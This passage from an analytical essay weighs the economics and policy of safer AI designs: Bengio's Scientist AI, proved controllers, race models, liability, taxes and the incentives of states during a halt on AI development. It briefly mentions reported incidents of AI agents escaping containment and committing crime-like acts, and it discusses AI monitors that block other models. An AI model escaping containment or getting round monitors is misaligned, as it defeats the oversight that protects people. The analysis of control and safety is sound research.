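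The economic premise is that people want results rather than advice, and that waiting for a human to approve each step is slow. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole job more than 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, so improving the software can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern writes that by around 2007, the humans in human-computer chess teams were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

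Sales since then support this premise. Anthropic said that by November 2025, six months after general release, its programming agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. At Davos earlier that year, Bengio had said that companies were investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Goldman. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that argues against relying on tools, also says companies build agents because their users want them.

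But the economic case for removing people is weaker where they are not the slow part. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes three weeks and a scientist takes one day to approve it, removing the scientist saves less than 5% of the time, while a predictor that picked better experiments could save far more.

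Bengio says a good predictor could be used to choose experiments by estimating how much information each would provide. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment would provide no information if each possible result were as likely under one theory as under the other. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second would provide, on average, about 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle the question. Zitnik expects scientists to keep choosing which experiments to pursue, but also thinks agentic methods will have to learn from the results.

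Gwern argues that acting also makes an AI better at answering questions. An AI that acts can choose which parts of a problem to focus on, how long to think, what to look up and which examples to learn from. Most training examples teach a model little because it already predicts them well, so a model that can choose the hard ones learns faster. Gwern's clearest example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

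Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning adds a great deal to a model's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model without first training the model on worked solutions, and the model's score on a hard American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to 71%. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o1 also suggests this, since the two predict text almost equally well but differ widely in ability.

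However, these results do not show that an AI has to pursue goals in the world to become intelligent. DeepSeek rewarded its model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and those answers affected no one outside the computer. Gwern also counts many choices inside a network as "actions", including attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the input. The Scientist AI would use attention too. Bengio and colleagues would even let a trained component choose which databases to search or programs to run, provided that training rewarded it only for bringing the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior. So a non-agentic system could have some of the advantages on Gwern's list. It would have more trouble matching what agents learn by practising long tasks and dealing with the consequences of their earlier choices.

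Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent could choose to only answer questions, so having more options cannot hurt it. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also doesn't account for buyers, who may pay more for a system that lacks a dangerous option. A bank might choose software that cannot transfer money rather than software that has learned not to.

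The argument is strong against a plan in which people approve everything a predictor suggests, but much weaker against Bengio's agentic Scientist AI, which would not have to wait for human approval. How well that system could compete depends on how much ability developers give up by not rewarding an agent for its results, which no experiment has measured.

### Adoption in an open race

Wiblin told Bengio he was a little sceptical, because companies ought to be rushing to build the Scientist AI if it would be safer and more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

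The first part of that answer no longer applies, because Bengio and colleagues have published their theory. The second part is believable, but companies also have a good reason to wait, because LawZero has not yet shown that its method works. As Wiblin pointed out, a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to the method would fall behind its main competitor if it failed. A company that was already behind would risk less by trying it.

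Companies might not adopt even a cheap safeguard, since it can still slow down a team in a hurry. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI research fellows, say that companies have often failed to deploy safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Jensen and colleagues' model of a race helps to show when a company would pay the tax. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance, and if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize. Suppose two developers perform equally well and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. One of them could give up 20% of its performance to cut its own risk to 1%. Its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 44%, and the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 81% to 89%. If the prize is worth 1, its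 expected winnings would change from

0.50 × 0.81 = 0.405

to

0.444 × 0.891 = 0.396

Giving up performance for safety would leave the developer slightly worse off, so it has no selfish reason to do it, even though the world would be much safer. But if a disaster would also cause the developer a loss worth more than 11% of the prize, it would be better off choosing safety. The result depends on how sharply the market rewards the best product. If losing 20% of its performance cut the developer's chance of winning to 30%, its loss from a disaster would have to be worth 1.7 times the prize to justify that choice.

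Governments could use liability to create such a cost, as Bengio suggests. Liability would work best for harms a company can afford to pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax of *R* × *M*, where *R* is a company's revenue from an AI and *M* is a misalignment score from 0 to 1. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a score of 0.1 would pay $1 billion. *M* would be hard to measure, since METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk in Anthropic's own models. The paper also proposes licences, with stricter requirements for more powerful systems. Licences would suit guaranteed safe AI well, because a regulator can check a certificate. They would help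 the Scientist AI only if regulators could agree on what counts as good evidence.

Some buyers may pay for safety without any new law. Bengio expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and the military, where a reckless action can be disastrous and a small loss of ability would matter less. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the Scientist AI to businesses as a way to monitor and block the models they already run. This should be easier to sell after the incidents Bengio discussed in September, in which agents escaped containment and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. Armed forces want reliable weapons, which could favour safer systems, but they may also want weapons that need less oversight. Gwern points out that a shortage of pilots to oversee drones pushed the US Air Force towards more autonomy.

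A coalition of states could also pay for development. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since extra computing may raise performance faster than safety. The model assumes that all developers use the same methods, so it applies only loosely to LawZero. Still, the C$300 million from Canada and Germany is far too little to stop rivals from competing, though other companies might copy a successful demonstration.

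In an open race, the guardrail has a reasonable chance of finding buyers, and verified software has a better chance. A full-size Scientist AI would probably need a clear advantage in ability or a law requiring its use.

### How much tax a state would accept during a halt

A halt would make it easier for safe systems to compete because ordinary AI would stop improving, at least legally. Without a halt, a safe system that started two years behind and improved at the same speed would stay two years behind, but during a halt it could catch up in two years. It would still have to compete with existing agents if people were allowed to keep using them, but those agents would not get much better.

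Suppose a full-size ordinary AI would be worth 100 units to a state, and the permitted safe system would be worth 100 − *t*, where *t* is the safety tax. Building the ordinary system in secret would bring the state another 20 units, because it would be ahead of its rivals. But inspectors would have a 50% chance of catching it, which would cost it 60 units in sanctions and lost trade. The secret project would also add a 1% chance of a disaster that cost the state 1,000 units. The state does better by keeping the agreement if

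100 − *t* ≥ 100 + 20 − (0.5 × 60) − (0.01 × 1,000)

The right side is 80, so the state would accept a tax of up to 20%. All these numbers are invented, but changing them shows what matters:

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable tax |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the project | 44% |
| Secrecy limits the project's value to 80 units | 40% |
| The state's leaders put the chance of disaster at 0.1% | 11% |
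| There are no inspectors | The state cheats even with no tax |

If computing costs were 15 units, a monitor that doubled them would impose a 15% tax, and the state would keep the agreement. A guardrail that multiplied them by 6.3 would impose a tax of about 80%, which is too high in every row of the table. A state that wanted a general-purpose AI but was offered only proved controllers would face a tax close to 100% on most tasks.

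Good inspection catches more cheats and forces the rest to stay small. If an exempt joint project used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a cheat could hide only 10²⁴, the project would be using 50 times as much computation. Its system could then be much less efficient than ordinary AI and still be more capable than anything a cheat could build. Reinforcement learning would reduce this advantage, since a cheat could use it to get more from a small model.

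The example also shows how an agreement can break down. A state that believes its main rival is already cheating may expect nobody to enforce the penalties. It would then weigh 10 units of added risk against a 20-unit benefit from not falling behind, so it would cheat even if the safe system were just as good. Even a competitive safe system would therefore not remove the need for inspections. Leaders also accept a smaller tax when they think ordinary AI is fairly safe, so good evidence of the danger might help preserve a halt as much as a better safe system would.

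### Competition after a halt ends

If governments simply lifted the halt, the safe system would again face open competition, perhaps from a worse position than before. Chips would be cheaper, and anyone could copy the Scientist AI's training method and add reinforcement learning. If Bengio is right that structured reasoning about causes makes a model more capable, this hybrid would have that advantage plus whatever reinforcement learning adds. Greater ability would therefore help the Scientist AI get adopted, but would not protect it for long from competitors who dropped the safety rules.

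Proved controllers should be harder to displace. A power company that has a certified controller has little reason to replace it with an uncertified one for a gain of 0.05%, and its regulator might not allow the change. Such standards tend to last in aviation and nuclear power, where every competitor has to meet them.

General-purpose systems would need a similar rule, requiring the same level of assurance from anyone who wanted to release a powerful AI. Every legal competitor would then face a safety tax, and companies would compete to reduce it. Governments would have to keep inspecting large computing sites to stop unlicensed projects, and the team running ARIA's programme already doubts that countries will agree on gatekeepers in time. The rule would keep many of the halt's controls in place, but it would be easier to defend politically if people could already buy a safe system that did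 most of what they wanted.
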